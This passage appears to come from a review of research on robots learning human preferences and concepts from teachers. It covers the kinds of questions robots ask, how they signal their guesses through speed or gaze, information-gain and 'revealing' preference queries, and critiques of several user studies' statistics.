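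People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked every time, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked fewer. One reason may be that some of Simon's requests were only intermediate steps. When the pair it needed differed from the current one in both pieces, it had to ask for two swaps, and the pair in between could be one it already knew how to classify. Such requests were more common when Simon asked less often. Several people noticed them and tested Simon on the pair instead of labelling it. A question that seems pointless may also make people less willing to answer the next one.

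Asked to choose, two-thirds of people preferred inviting questions to letting Simon ask once it judged that their examples had stopped helping. They also rated inviting questions the most enjoyable way to teach, at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the other two ways of asking and 4.9 for no questions. So people mainly objected to losing control over when the robot asked. Four people failed to teach the exact concept when they invited questions, which may be a drawback of this approach, but performance did not differ significantly between the three ways of asking.

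Another reason to leave people some control is that a robot can only ask about possibilities it already represents. Simon's software ignored the distance between the two pieces, so if a teacher's idea of a house had depended on that distance, none of Simon's questions could have revealed this.

### Examples, demonstrations and features

Simon's questions in both studies were label queries. Cakmak and Thomaz studied which kinds of question people ask when they are learning. Twelve people watched videos of simple tasks, such as stacking coloured discs to represent a sandwich, and then questioned the experimenter before attempting the task themselves. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, such as whether the way they held an object mattered, 14% were label queries, and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

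People also used gestures, generally alongside words. In 59% of their feature queries they pointed at something, held it up or acted out what they meant. One person asked "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" while trying several grips. Simon's gestures in the pilot had to convey the whole question, while the people's gestures only had to show which grip or object their words referred to.

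Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people guide Simon's arm through three kitchen skills and answer two scripted questions about each. For the label queries, Simon poured cereal one way and asked whether that was acceptable. For the demonstration queries, it moved its arm to a new starting point and asked the person to show it how to add salt from there. For the feature queries, it asked whether it should keep a bottle at a certain angle and whether it could pour from different heights.

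| Type of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 seconds | 24.1 seconds | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Feature | 9.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

People judged feature queries the smartest, and that preference is statistically significant, but the differences in ease are not. Each type of question was used with only one skill, so people may partly have been judging the skill. Because Simon's questions were scripted and the robot did not learn from the answers, the experiment doesn't show which type of question helps a robot learn most.

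Feature queries are especially useful for learning preferences because they can show whether a person doesn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it, which demonstrations alone cannot do. They are also harder to get right. Five of the 18 people had trouble understanding at least one of Simon's feature queries, even though the robot spoke them aloud and acted them out. The experimenter had to repeat the question for them. All five were non-native speakers of English.

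Yes-or-no answers also left things out. One person could not answer yes or no about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Another said yes to one of Simon's ways of pouring cereal, then wrote on the questionnaire that it would only work with a full box. A robot that learned only from the yes would have become more confident in a rule its teacher did not hold. Some people said they had kept such details for the questionnaire because they did not expect the robot to understand them.

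### Getting accurate answers

Someone may understand a question, be willing to answer it and still get it wrong. A slightly less informative question can therefore be the better choice if people find it easier to answer. In the lesson about "red", asking about the large red circle was worth 1 bit and asking about the large red square 0.81 bits, if the person always answered correctly. If people got the question about the circle wrong 3% of the time, it would be worth about the same as the one about the square, and if they got it wrong 10% of the time, only 0.53 bits.

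In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) apply this idea to a robot that has to work out which of several similar objects a person means. They argue that hard questions draw wrong or uncertain answers, which then require further questions. For a question about colour or shape, for example, their system accounts for both how easily a person can answer it and how far it would narrow down the candidates.

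Another approach is to give people more information along with the question. *Phrasing Questions* (2009) argues that the wording should make clear what the robot believes and why it is asking. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) tested whether people answer more accurately when a robot's questions include information about its own state. According to Cakmak's summary of this line of work, describing the context, the robot's uncertainty or its intentions helped to varying degrees.

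In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) looked for the best combination of such additions, including a predicted answer and a request for feedback. In one study, people labeled records of their own activities. In a second, they sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged whether strangers could be interrupted at work.

In 2012, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey reported two more experiments in which robots asked questions of people who were not supervising them. In one, a toy robot asked about the shapes of blocks, and in the other, a mobile robot asked where it was. The same combination of added information produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it did better than the combination that a group of human-robot interaction specialists had predicted would be best. Chao and colleagues had similarly misjudged Simon's gestures,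 which they believed people would easily understand.

Both of these experiments concern perception. A block has a definite shape and a robot has a definite location, so researchers can check each answer against the facts. The email study comes closer to preferences, since people file their mail as they like, but the person answering was guessing about someone else. When a robot asks people about their own preferences, their answer is often the only evidence. If the robot adds that it thinks they don't mind coffee near the laptop and they agree, the guess may be right, or they may have no firm view and be going along with it. Stating a guess could therefore help people identify a block but make their answers about preferences less reliable.

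## A robot that shows its guess while it is being taught

Simon's questions made lessons more efficient but took some control away from the teacher. Huang and colleagues tried to leave the person in charge. In their sorting task, the person picks up an object, and the robot indicates which bin it expects them to choose before they put the object down. The person still chooses every example and doesn't have to stop to test the robot or answer a question. Sophie could look around before acting because she was doing the task. In teaching by demonstration, the learner watches the person act, so its progress stays hidden unless designers add a signal like this one.

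### From belief to guess

The robot's software holds a belief over many candidate sets of weights. For each set, the noisy-choice model gives the chance that a person with those preferences would choose each bin. The software averages these chances, counting the more probable preferences more heavily:

expected chance of a bin = sum over all candidate preferences of (probability of the preference × chance that someone with that preference chooses the bin)

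The robot indicates the bin with the highest expected chance, and the same number sets its speed:

speed = maximum speed × expected chance of the indicated bin

The full rule for speed has one more factor, the chance that the action turns out as expected. In the sorting task, this chance is always 1.

In the experiments, two rings of objects surrounded three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Suppose the software considers only two hypotheses, that everything goes in the nearest bin or that the person follows both rules. It starts out biased toward the first, with a probability of 0.99. Under either hypothesis, the person chooses the expected bin 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

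The person now picks up an outer-ring object whose nearest bin has the wrong shape. The expected chance of the nearest bin is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.89, so the robot heads for it at 89% of its maximum speed. The person puts the object in the bin that matches its shape, and the software updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If the person keeps choosing objects of this kind, the lesson runs as follows.

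| Outer-ring examples so far | Belief in the true rules | Robot's next guess | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Nearest bin (wrong) | 89% |
| 1 | 0.15 | Nearest bin (wrong) | 77% |
| 2 | 0.77 | Same shape (right) | 70% |
| 3 | 0.98 | Same shape (right) | 89% |

The robot makes the same wrong guess twice, so a teacher who ignores its speed will think that the first example had no effect. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) notes that a robot may be learning continuously while its teacher notices only once its behaviour has visibly changed. Here the drop from 89% to 77% is the only early sign of learning. But the robot moves just as fast when it is confidently wrong at the start as when it is confidently right at the end, so the teacher can tell these apart only by knowing the correct bin.

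The robot's speed also depends on how predictable the next placement is, and a placement can be predictable even when the robot knows little about the person's preferences. Under both hypotheses, an inner-ring object goes in the nearest bin, so the robot would make that guess at 90% speed whatever it believed, and would learn nothing from the example. Someone who picked up only inner-ring objects would see a run of quick, correct guesses and might never discover that the robot was wrong about the outer ring.

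### An ideal teacher

Before testing the idea on people, Huang and colleagues worked out how an ideal teacher would use these guesses. The teacher knows how the robot learns from each example but doesn't know what belief it started with or which features it has. The teacher therefore holds a belief about the robot's belief, spread over several candidate learners, and repeats three steps:

1. After each guess, the teacher raises the probability of the candidates that were likely to make that guess at that speed, and lowers the others.
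2. The teacher works out how the example just given will change each candidate's belief.
3. The teacher chooses the next example that should raise the robot's accuracy most, averaged over the candidates. Accuracy here means the average probability that the robot gives to the correct bin.

Suppose the candidates are the biased learner above and an open-minded one that gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The teacher initially considers the open-minded learner ten times as likely, the ratio Huang and colleagues used for their default learner. When the robot guesses the nearest bin for the first outer-ring object, the probability that it is biased rises only from 9% to 16%, because an open-minded learner could easily have made the same guess. The robot's speed makes it almost certain that the robot is biased, because an open-minded learner would have moved at about 48% of the maximum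 speed, and the model assumes that the teacher can judge speed to within roughly 5% of the maximum.

One outer-ring example raises the open-minded learner's belief in the true rules to 0.95, while the biased learner needs three to reach that level. A teacher who mistook the biased learner for the open-minded one would move on too soon.

Huang and colleagues simulated this teacher and a simpler one, who keeps a single estimate of the robot's belief and revises it only when the robot's guess, or the speed of that guess, is unexpected. Each task had three bins and 50 objects described by three features. The robot differed from what the teacher would normally expect in one of three ways.

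| Mismatch | The learner's problem | Can it learn the task? | Did feedback lead to better examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | It starts out strongly favouring an arbitrary set of weights | Yes | Yes |
| Missing feature | It ignores one of the three features | No | No |
| Wrong generalisation | It learns separate weights for each bin | No | No |

The third learner might work out that red objects go in the first bin, but it could not learn the general rule that objects go in the bin of their own colour. No choice of examples can make up for this limitation or for a missing feature.

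Feedback had a broader effect on the teachers' estimates of the robot. Without feedback, they substantially overestimated how well the robot was doing. The teacher who considered several candidate learners was almost exactly right under all three mismatches when given feedback, and the simpler teacher was accurate under most of them. Even when the robot can't learn the task, a good estimate lets the teacher stop teaching sooner and avoid relying on the robot.

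Huang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the teacher's list of candidates always included the true learner. This assumption is generous, and the near-perfect estimates depend on it. For the missing feature, the list consisted of one complete learner and three that each lacked a different feature. A person would first have to consider that the robot might have no notion of shape.

### Doubt about a feature the robot lacks

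A robot with no feature for shape cannot show doubt about whether shape matters, just as Simon could ask only about possibilities its software represented.

The robot may still slow down. Suppose the software measures only distance, and gives a probability of 0.9 to the nearest-bin rule and 0.1 to the person having no preference among the three bins. The robot guesses the nearest bin at 84% speed. After the person has put two outer-ring objects in bins farther away, its belief in the nearest-bin rule falls to 0.17 and its speed to 43%. The robot now appears unsure, but it is unsure only about whether the placements follow any pattern at all. The two examples also reduce its expected chance of choosing the right bin for an inner-ring object from 84% to 43%, although it had been handling those objects well.

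The teacher is better placed to find the problem. If the robot guesses right for the inner ring but wrong for the outer one, the teacher can see where it is failing, and someone who knows the outer-ring rule may realise that the robot can't take account of shape.

Software can detect part of the problem by itself. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a number to the noisy-choice model for how closely a person's behaviour follows the reward function. At zero the person acts at random, and at high values they almost always do what scores best. Most systems fix this number in advance, but theirs estimates it along with the weights. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every set of weights, the software is probably missing a feature.

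In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The software had a feature for distance to a laptop, and when people tried to avoid the laptop, it inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, its confidence was low under every hypothesis.

The software's confidence can be misleading, as two further cases showed. From a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also happened to stay well clear of the laptop, so the software became confident that the laptop was the reason. In the other case, confidence was low after a single demonstration even though the software had the relevant feature, distance to the table. People lowered the cup gradually, whereas the feature rewarded going straight down, so each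 demonstration looked noisy on its own. All 12 together pointed to the right preference.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops adjusting its existing weights and starts learning a new feature when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person still has to teach it what that feature is, since low confidence indicates only that something is missing.

### Eighty-seven teachers online

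Huang and colleagues recruited 87 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had them teach a virtual character the two sorting rules. When a person clicked on an object, the character moved to the bin it expected and announced its guess. The object then went to the correct bin, and the character acknowledged any mistake. The researchers asked people to give as few examples as possible while making sure the character learned.

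Each person taught one of three kinds of learner: one with no initial bias, one with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, or one with no feature for shape. They taught it twice, first without feedback and then with feedback.

| Learner | Share of outer-ring examples with feedback | Learner's accuracy | Teachers' final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial bias | No reported change | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
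| Biased towards nearest bin | Higher | Higher | No significant change |
| No shape feature | Higher | Lower | More accurate for the outer-ring rule |

The researchers show accuracy only as curves and give the direction and significance of the differences in the text. People gave both learners that had trouble with the outer ring a larger share of outer-ring examples when those learners showed their guesses. This is clear evidence that people saw where the learner was failing and aimed their examples there. With all the learners, people also found it much easier to tell what the learner didn't know when it showed its guesses.

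Targeting improved accuracy only when the learner could use the examples. The learner with no shape feature couldn't use them, and its accuracy fell even though people gave it more examples in total. This is probably because, as in the distance-only example above, outer-ring placements weakened the nearest-bin rule that the learner had right. Its teachers ended up with a much better idea of what it could do, but they were less happy to teach it again.

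Feedback improved the biased learner's accuracy but not its teachers' final estimates of it, while the unbiased learner's teachers became better judges of it without teaching it any better. People had underrated the unbiased learner, so feedback mainly reassured them that it had learned both rules. For the biased learner, the final rating may have come too late to show the benefit of feedback, because a person can see a wrong guess early on, correct it, and finish with much the same opinion of the learner as someone who never saw the guess.

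The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Eighty-seven people each taught twice, which gives at most 174 final scores, but the published statistics imply more than 1,900 data points. The analysis probably counted the learner's accuracy after every example, and scores from the same lesson are not independent.

The lesson with feedback also always came second, so practice could have helped. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, explains that people who saw the guesses first would have remembered the learner's limitations when they later taught without seeing the guesses. Everyone also completed a practice task and passed a quiz on the rules beforehand. Practice alone would not easily explain why one learner improved, another got worse and the third stayed the same.

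### Whether speed added anything

Another group taught the biased learner through a character that always moved at the same speed, so people saw its guess but not its confidence. The learner's final accuracy, the share of outer-ring examples and the number of examples did not differ significantly from those in the group that saw both. People who saw only the guess tended to overestimate how well the character had learned the outer-ring rule, perhaps because the constant speed looked like constant confidence. But they found it easier to know when to stop and were happier to teach again.

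Huang and colleagues made this comparison only with the biased learner, which starts out fast because it is confident in its wrong guesses. This made it hard for speed to show a benefit, since the wrong guesses already show the teacher what to correct. Speed might be more useful with an unbiased learner, whose early guesses can be right by luck.

The speed rule drew on two earlier studies of how people read a robot's movements. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, showed 11 people videos of a robot arm moving puzzle pieces on spoken instructions. Observers' ratings of the arm's confidence correlated at 0.73 with its internal measure when it moved more slowly and waited longer the less sure it was, compared with 0.40 when its timing was constant. But the arm changed its speed and waiting time together, so the improvement may have come mostly from the waiting.

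In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had 40 people rate a robot arm handing over a cup. The arm seemed less confident when it moved slowly, but a pause had a larger effect. Slowness also made the cup seem heavier, so a person may think the robot is slow because of the object, not because it is unsure. People can misread pauses too. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten observers judged an arm more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting an object. A faster approach made it seem only marginally more confident.

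*Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, a larger online experiment with 167 people, found that a robot's gaze, arm speed and pauses all affect how confident and eager to learn it seems. But the participants only imagined that they had taught the robot, and people in all four studies were asked to judge the robot's manner. Someone busy choosing the next example may not notice the same cues.

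### The same task with a real robot

Huang and colleagues repeated the task in person with a PR2, a research robot with a movable head. They used only the biased learner, since feedback had helped it most. The PR2 turned its head towards the bin it expected, and turned faster when it was more confident. Almost none of the 17 participants noticed the changes in speed. The ideal teacher had relied on small differences in speed, so the simulations probably overstate what a real teacher can learn from a single guess.

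Only the nine people who worked out what the robot's gaze meant taught the robot better with it. Their estimates improved significantly only for the inner-ring rule, which was easy for the robot to learn. As in the online study, people could aim their examples at the robot's weakness without estimating that weakness any better.

The researchers told nobody what the gaze meant, to see whether people would pick it up naturally. They write that the effects are stronger when people know what feedback to expect, but they compared people who had worked out the gaze's meaning with people who hadn't. As in Simon's pilot, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they watched the robot. The online character removed the ambiguity by announcing its guesses in words, but that experiment also differed in its setting and participants. Huang and colleagues suggest explaining the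 gaze in future work. Explaining it to a randomly chosen half of the teachers would show how much the explanation helps.

The other eight people misunderstood the gaze but still said it helped them tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching, even though their estimates were no more accurate than before. Those two ratings came from seven questions, and both results are barely significant, so they could be due to chance. If they hold up, asking people whether a signal helped them understand a robot is a poor way to find out whether it did.

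## Questions chosen to show what has already been learned

A preference query, which asks someone to choose between two routes, is harder to overlook than the turn of a robot's head. But people may treat the question as evidence of what the robot hasn't learned yet, and a question whose answer would teach the robot a lot can mislead them about that.

### What one answer is worth

In active preference learning, the robot chooses its own preference queries. The usual method scores every available question by its information gain and asks the one with the highest score. It remains in use: *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to reward functions that take the form of neural networks. The score is the difference between two uncertainties:

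information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the robot knew the person's preference

Both are measured in bits. If the person chooses the first option with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

For the coffee-carrying arm, the two equally likely hypotheses about the laptop gave the farther route probabilities of 0.88 and 0.5. The calculation then runs as follows:

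1. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the chance that the person picks the farther route is 0.69, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is H(0.69), or 0.89 bits.
2. If the robot knew that the person cared, its uncertainty would be H(0.88), or 0.53 bits. If it knew that they didn't, it would be H(0.5), or 1 bit. The average is 0.76 bits.
3. The information gain is 0.89 − 0.76, or about 0.13 bits.

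The robot started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so it can expect one answer to remove about an eighth of it. If both routes were equally far from the laptop, the expected gain would be zero. A larger difference in distance would raise the expected gain, but never above 0.31 bits, because someone who doesn't care about the laptop would still choose at random.

### Questions that people can answer

An older method, volume removal, scores a question only by how hard it is for the robot to predict the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a question showing the person the same route twice gets the highest score. With two options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities that the robot gives to each answer. Two identical routes score 0.50, while the laptop question scores 0.43. The robot can't predict which of two identical routes the person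 will pick, but it learns nothing from the answer because the person has no reason to prefer either. Information gain gives this question a score of zero.

In practice, the search usually finds a better question than a choice between two identical routes, but the options can still be hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain favours questions that the person can answer confidently but whose answers the robot can't predict. In tests on four tasks, simulated users gave 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers on average when the robot used information gain, and 5.1 to 6.0 when it used volume removal.

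Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions from a real one-armed Fetch robot. Each person saw 15 questions from each method in random order and rated how easy each one was. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the software had learned from the information-gain questions. Newer methods also aim for easy questions. The 25 people in a study of *CRED* (2026) found its questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than the alternatives.

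In the same work, the robot also stops asking questions when even the best one isn't worth the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes. This saves the person from answering redundant questions but, as one of Simon's teachers found, the robot's silence doesn't show what it has learned.

### A question about dishes

A person can find a robot's question easy to answer and still misjudge what the robot already knows. *Here's What I've Learned*, by Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (online 2021, journal 2022), describes a robot that is putting away dishes. It knows that the person wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows one route that stays close to the table and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high throughout and so doesn't stack them. The robot learns about height from the answer, but because the routes also differ in whether the dishes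 get stacked, the person may conclude that the robot is unsure about stacking too.

The researchers' method lets the robot anticipate this misunderstanding. The robot first summarizes its belief. It finds the best route for each preference it still considers possible and measures that route's features. The summary is the mean and standard deviation, or spread, of each feature across these routes.

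Suppose height runs from 0 to 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting the dishes carried low (a height weight of −2) or high (+2). It has already learned that the distance between the dishes and the stack has a weight of −1. A route that comes down in time to stack the dishes can average at most 0.6 in height, while one that stays at height 1 misses the stack by a distance of 1. If the person wants the dishes low, the best route has a height of 0. If they want them high, the best route averages 0.6 and still stacks the dishes, since its score of 1.2 beats the 1.0 of the route that stays high. The robot's summary is a mean height of 0.3 with a spread of 0.3, and a mean stacking distance of 0 with a spread of 0. The robot would stack the dishes in either case but is unsure how high to carry them.

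Next comes a model of how a person interprets a question. It assumes that people expect the routes in a question to resemble what the robot has learned. If a feature differs between the two routes, the person infers that the robot is unsure about it, and if it stays the same, that the robot has learned it. The model calculates the mean and spread of each feature across the two routes and compares them with the robot's summary:

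chance that a robot with this summary asks this question ∝ e^(−squared distance between the question's means and spreads and those in the summary)

The model then derives the person's belief about the robot by applying Bayes' rule to the last few questions. This assumes that people forget earlier questions and think the robot's knowledge stayed the same across the ones they remember.

Finally, the robot chooses the question with the highest combined score:

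score = information gain + λ × probability that the person, having seen the question, gives to the robot's true summary

λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. At λ = 0 it asks purely informative questions, and at very high values it asks purely revealing ones. The table compares the paper's three kinds of question, using the numbers from the example above. The last column gives e^(−squared distance), which is 1 for a perfect match with the robot's summary.

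| Question | First route | Second route | Information gain | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Stays low, stacks the dishes | Stays high, misses the stack | 0.41 bits | 0.56 |
| Revealing | Low then high, stacks the dishes | High then low, stacks the dishes, same average height | 0 bits | 0.91 |
| Combined | Stays low, stacks the dishes | Starts high, comes down to stack the dishes | 0.22 bits | 1.00 |

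With λ = 1 and the match used in place of the person's probability, the combined question scores 1.22, the informative one 0.97 and the revealing one 0.91. If λ is below about 0.4, the informative question scores highest.

The combined question is also the best match here, ahead of the one the paper describes as purely revealing. The two routes in that question have the same average height, so there is no spread in that feature. The formula therefore treats the question as coming from a robot that is sure about height, even though a person watching would see the height change. The combined question shows the best route for each of the two remaining preferences, which both reveals the robot's uncertainty and helps resolve it. So the robot's goals of being understood and learning conflict less in this example than the paper suggests. They conflict more once the robot has nearly finished learning,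 because a question that matches its belief then shows two almost identical routes.

The researchers prove that the combined method gradually shifts towards revealing questions if the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers are consistent. Each answer leaves less for the robot to learn, so the second term of the score comes to dominate. The stopping rule from *Asking Easy Questions* would end the session at roughly this point. The combined method continues, so the person spends time on questions that teach the robot little but show them what it has learned.

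### What viewers infer

The researchers first tested the methods on 100 simulated people, each of whom answered 20 questions from a simulated robot arm. The arm had to learn how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. The table gives the results at the end of the session. "Misjudgement" is the gap between what the robot had learned and what the simulated person thought it had learned. Regret is again lost reward.

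| Questions | Misjudgement | Regret | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Informative | 0.73 | Below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined | 0.39 | Below 0.01 | 33% |

Simulated people learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no more from revealing questions than from random ones. The combined questions worked well for both the people and the robot. The paper describes them as slightly easier than informative questions, but how often simulated people said "I don't know" did not differ significantly between the two by the end of the session.

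The simulated people interpreted questions using the same model that the robot used to choose them, so the low misjudgement scores mainly confirm that the optimisation works and are not evidence about real people. The simulations are more useful for setting λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut misjudgement from 0.39 to 0.33 but increased regret from 0.001 to 0.008, and at 100 the robot learned about as slowly as it did from random questions. The simulations also suggest that a single question is not enough. Simulated people who remembered only the latest question did not improve their picture of the robot during the session, but those who remembered three did.

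The researchers tested the model with 50 online participants, who watched videos of the arm's questions in sets of three. After each set, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

| What the robot was unsure about | Height | Ball | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Height and ball | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

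People could tell which preferences the robot was unsure about, although nobody had told them. In a follow-up with another 50 people, it made no significant difference whether each question varied both uncertain features or only one.

The surveys support the idea that people infer a robot's uncertainty from what varies in its questions. But the robot asked only purely revealing questions, which the researchers chose because they expected them to be the clearest. The surveys therefore don't show how well people understand the combined questions, which also have to teach the robot something. Participants also didn't have to teach the robot, so they could give the videos their full attention.

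### Ten people at a time

The two in-person studies compared informative questions with combined ones on a real Fetch robot. In the first, ten people taught the robot their own preferences for stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects. They answered eight questions for each task with each method and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|
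| The questions were easy to answer | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| The robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| The final behaviour matched the person's preferences | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. The researchers conclude that the robot learned equally well with both methods. This is weak evidence, because a study of ten people's opinions could have missed a modest difference in either direction. The preferences were people's own, so the researchers had no true reward function to compare with what the robot had learned. The published statistics also imply about 80 observations, so the researchers seem to have treated several ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

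A second study, with ten new people, tested whether they could identify a gap in the robot's knowledge. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning the choice of cup. After 12 informative questions, people were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. They rated its grasp of the shelf at 4.5 out of 7 and of the front-or-back position at 4.2, although it had learned both. With the combined questions, these ratings rose to 6.1 and 6.6, and *Here's What I've Learned* reports that people correctly recognised that the robot had not learned which cup to pick up. The size of that last effect is unclear because the appendix lists the same figures for the cup as for a separate question about how interpretable the robot was, presumably because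 of a copying error.

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions when they got the combined ones, but nobody stopped before the maximum of 12 with the informative ones. Here a better mental model led people to stop after about half as many questions.

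However, a robot could give people the same information by showing its best route after each answer. The combined questions nearly do this once the robot has almost finished learning, and the study has no comparison that would show whether choosing special questions adds anything. It also tests only one of the two mistakes people can make about when to stop. The robot had learned the right preference by the time people judged it ready, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have judged a robot ready when it was confident but wrong.

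### Why progress can be invisible

A later experiment provides independent evidence that informative questions can hide what a robot has learned. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this gets worse as the robot improves. To gain the most information, the robot looks for options that score equally under its current best guess of the person's preferences, so that the person's answer breaks the tie. With the linear reward functions studied in the paper, the options that best meet this condition score close to zero under the guess. When the guess is nearly right, those options also score close to zero under the person's true preferences, so the person sees mediocre behaviour even though the robot has learned most of what they want.

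Their alternative searches for new options near the ones the person has ranked highly, then selects a few that are easy to tell apart. Fourteen people used it and two other methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to make expressive gestures. They rated how much the robot adapted to their input at 5.2 out of 8 with the new method and 4.5 with pure information gain, a significant difference. They liked information gain least of the three methods but did not find it significantly harder to use than the new one.

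All participants could also press a button to see the behaviour the robot currently rated best. The button evidently did not make up for questions that showed no progress, though Dennler and colleagues don't report how often people pressed it.

The new method made progress more visible, but in simulations with four features it recovered the person's weights less accurately than pure information gain did. Average alignment was 0.88 for the new method and 0.93 for pure information gain, where 1 is perfect. With 32 features, the new method was more accurate, at 0.52 compared with 0.37.

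### From a better picture to better teaching

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey name two practical benefits of revealing questions: people can tell when the robot is ready, and they can focus further teaching on whatever it still doesn't understand. The stacking study supports the first benefit, but none of their studies tests the second. Participants could choose between two routes or say that they didn't know, and the robot decided what to ask next. Someone who realised the robot hadn't learned which cup to pick up had no way to act on this. The evidence is therefore limited to better predictions and better-placed trust, which are useful in themselves.

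Some participants were unsure how to choose between a route that carried the dishes at the right height but missed the stack and one that stacked them but at the wrong height. The researchers had expected people to choose according to whichever feature mattered more to them. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when its purpose is to reveal what has been learned, but should vary only one when its purpose is to gather information. Merker and colleagues instead introduce the questions with an explanation that names the uncertain feature.

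Testing the second benefit requires a task in which people choose what to teach. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) used a card-sorting game. A rule might put red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other, while green cards can go in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner responds with a statement about the rule. People tend to keep placing typical cards, such as red and blue ones, and neglect cards that would rule out other explanations.

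The researchers' learner uses the cards its teacher chooses to estimate what the teacher believes about it. If the teacher seems to have a mistaken idea, the learner corrects it. For example, it might acknowledge that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule concerns shape, then add that the rule could still concern fill. Two comparison learners could say only how sure they were about some part of the rule. They sometimes made two such statements at once to keep the amount of feedback similar. Thirty-five people took part in person, and the analysis covered 30 of them. People chose significantly more informative cards when the learner corrected their beliefs. Informativeness is close to targeting, because a card is informative only if it addresses something the learner has not yet worked out. However, people were teaching a rule that the researchers had assigned, not their own preference.

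*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) applies the idea to preferences. As with Simon's concepts, a teacher who knows the answer can in principle be more efficient than a learner that chooses its own questions. The learner can expect at most 1 bit from each two-option question, while the teacher can choose a comparison that rules out three-quarters of the possibilities, which provides 2 bits. In simulations, an ideal teacher who always knew the learner's belief needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they repeated things the learner already knew.

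They then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed the correct arrangement. Participants taught by building two arrangements and marking the better one, and they alternated with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see. Each person taught under three conditions:

- The robot gave no information about what it had learned.
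- Before each of the person's turns, it showed a pair of arrangements that summarised its average belief.
- Before each of the person's turns, it showed the pair that would best correct what the person was likely to believe about it.

The third condition produced the best final results. Those results also reflect the second teacher's work, so the fairest measure of people's own teaching is how much regret they removed during their own turns. On this measure, the corrective statements were significantly better than no information, but only slightly better than the simple summary, and that difference was not significant. The advantage over no information was 0.24 standard deviations of the differences between each person's scores. If those differences follow a normal distribution, about 60% of people taught better with the corrective statements than with no information, compared with 50% by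 chance.

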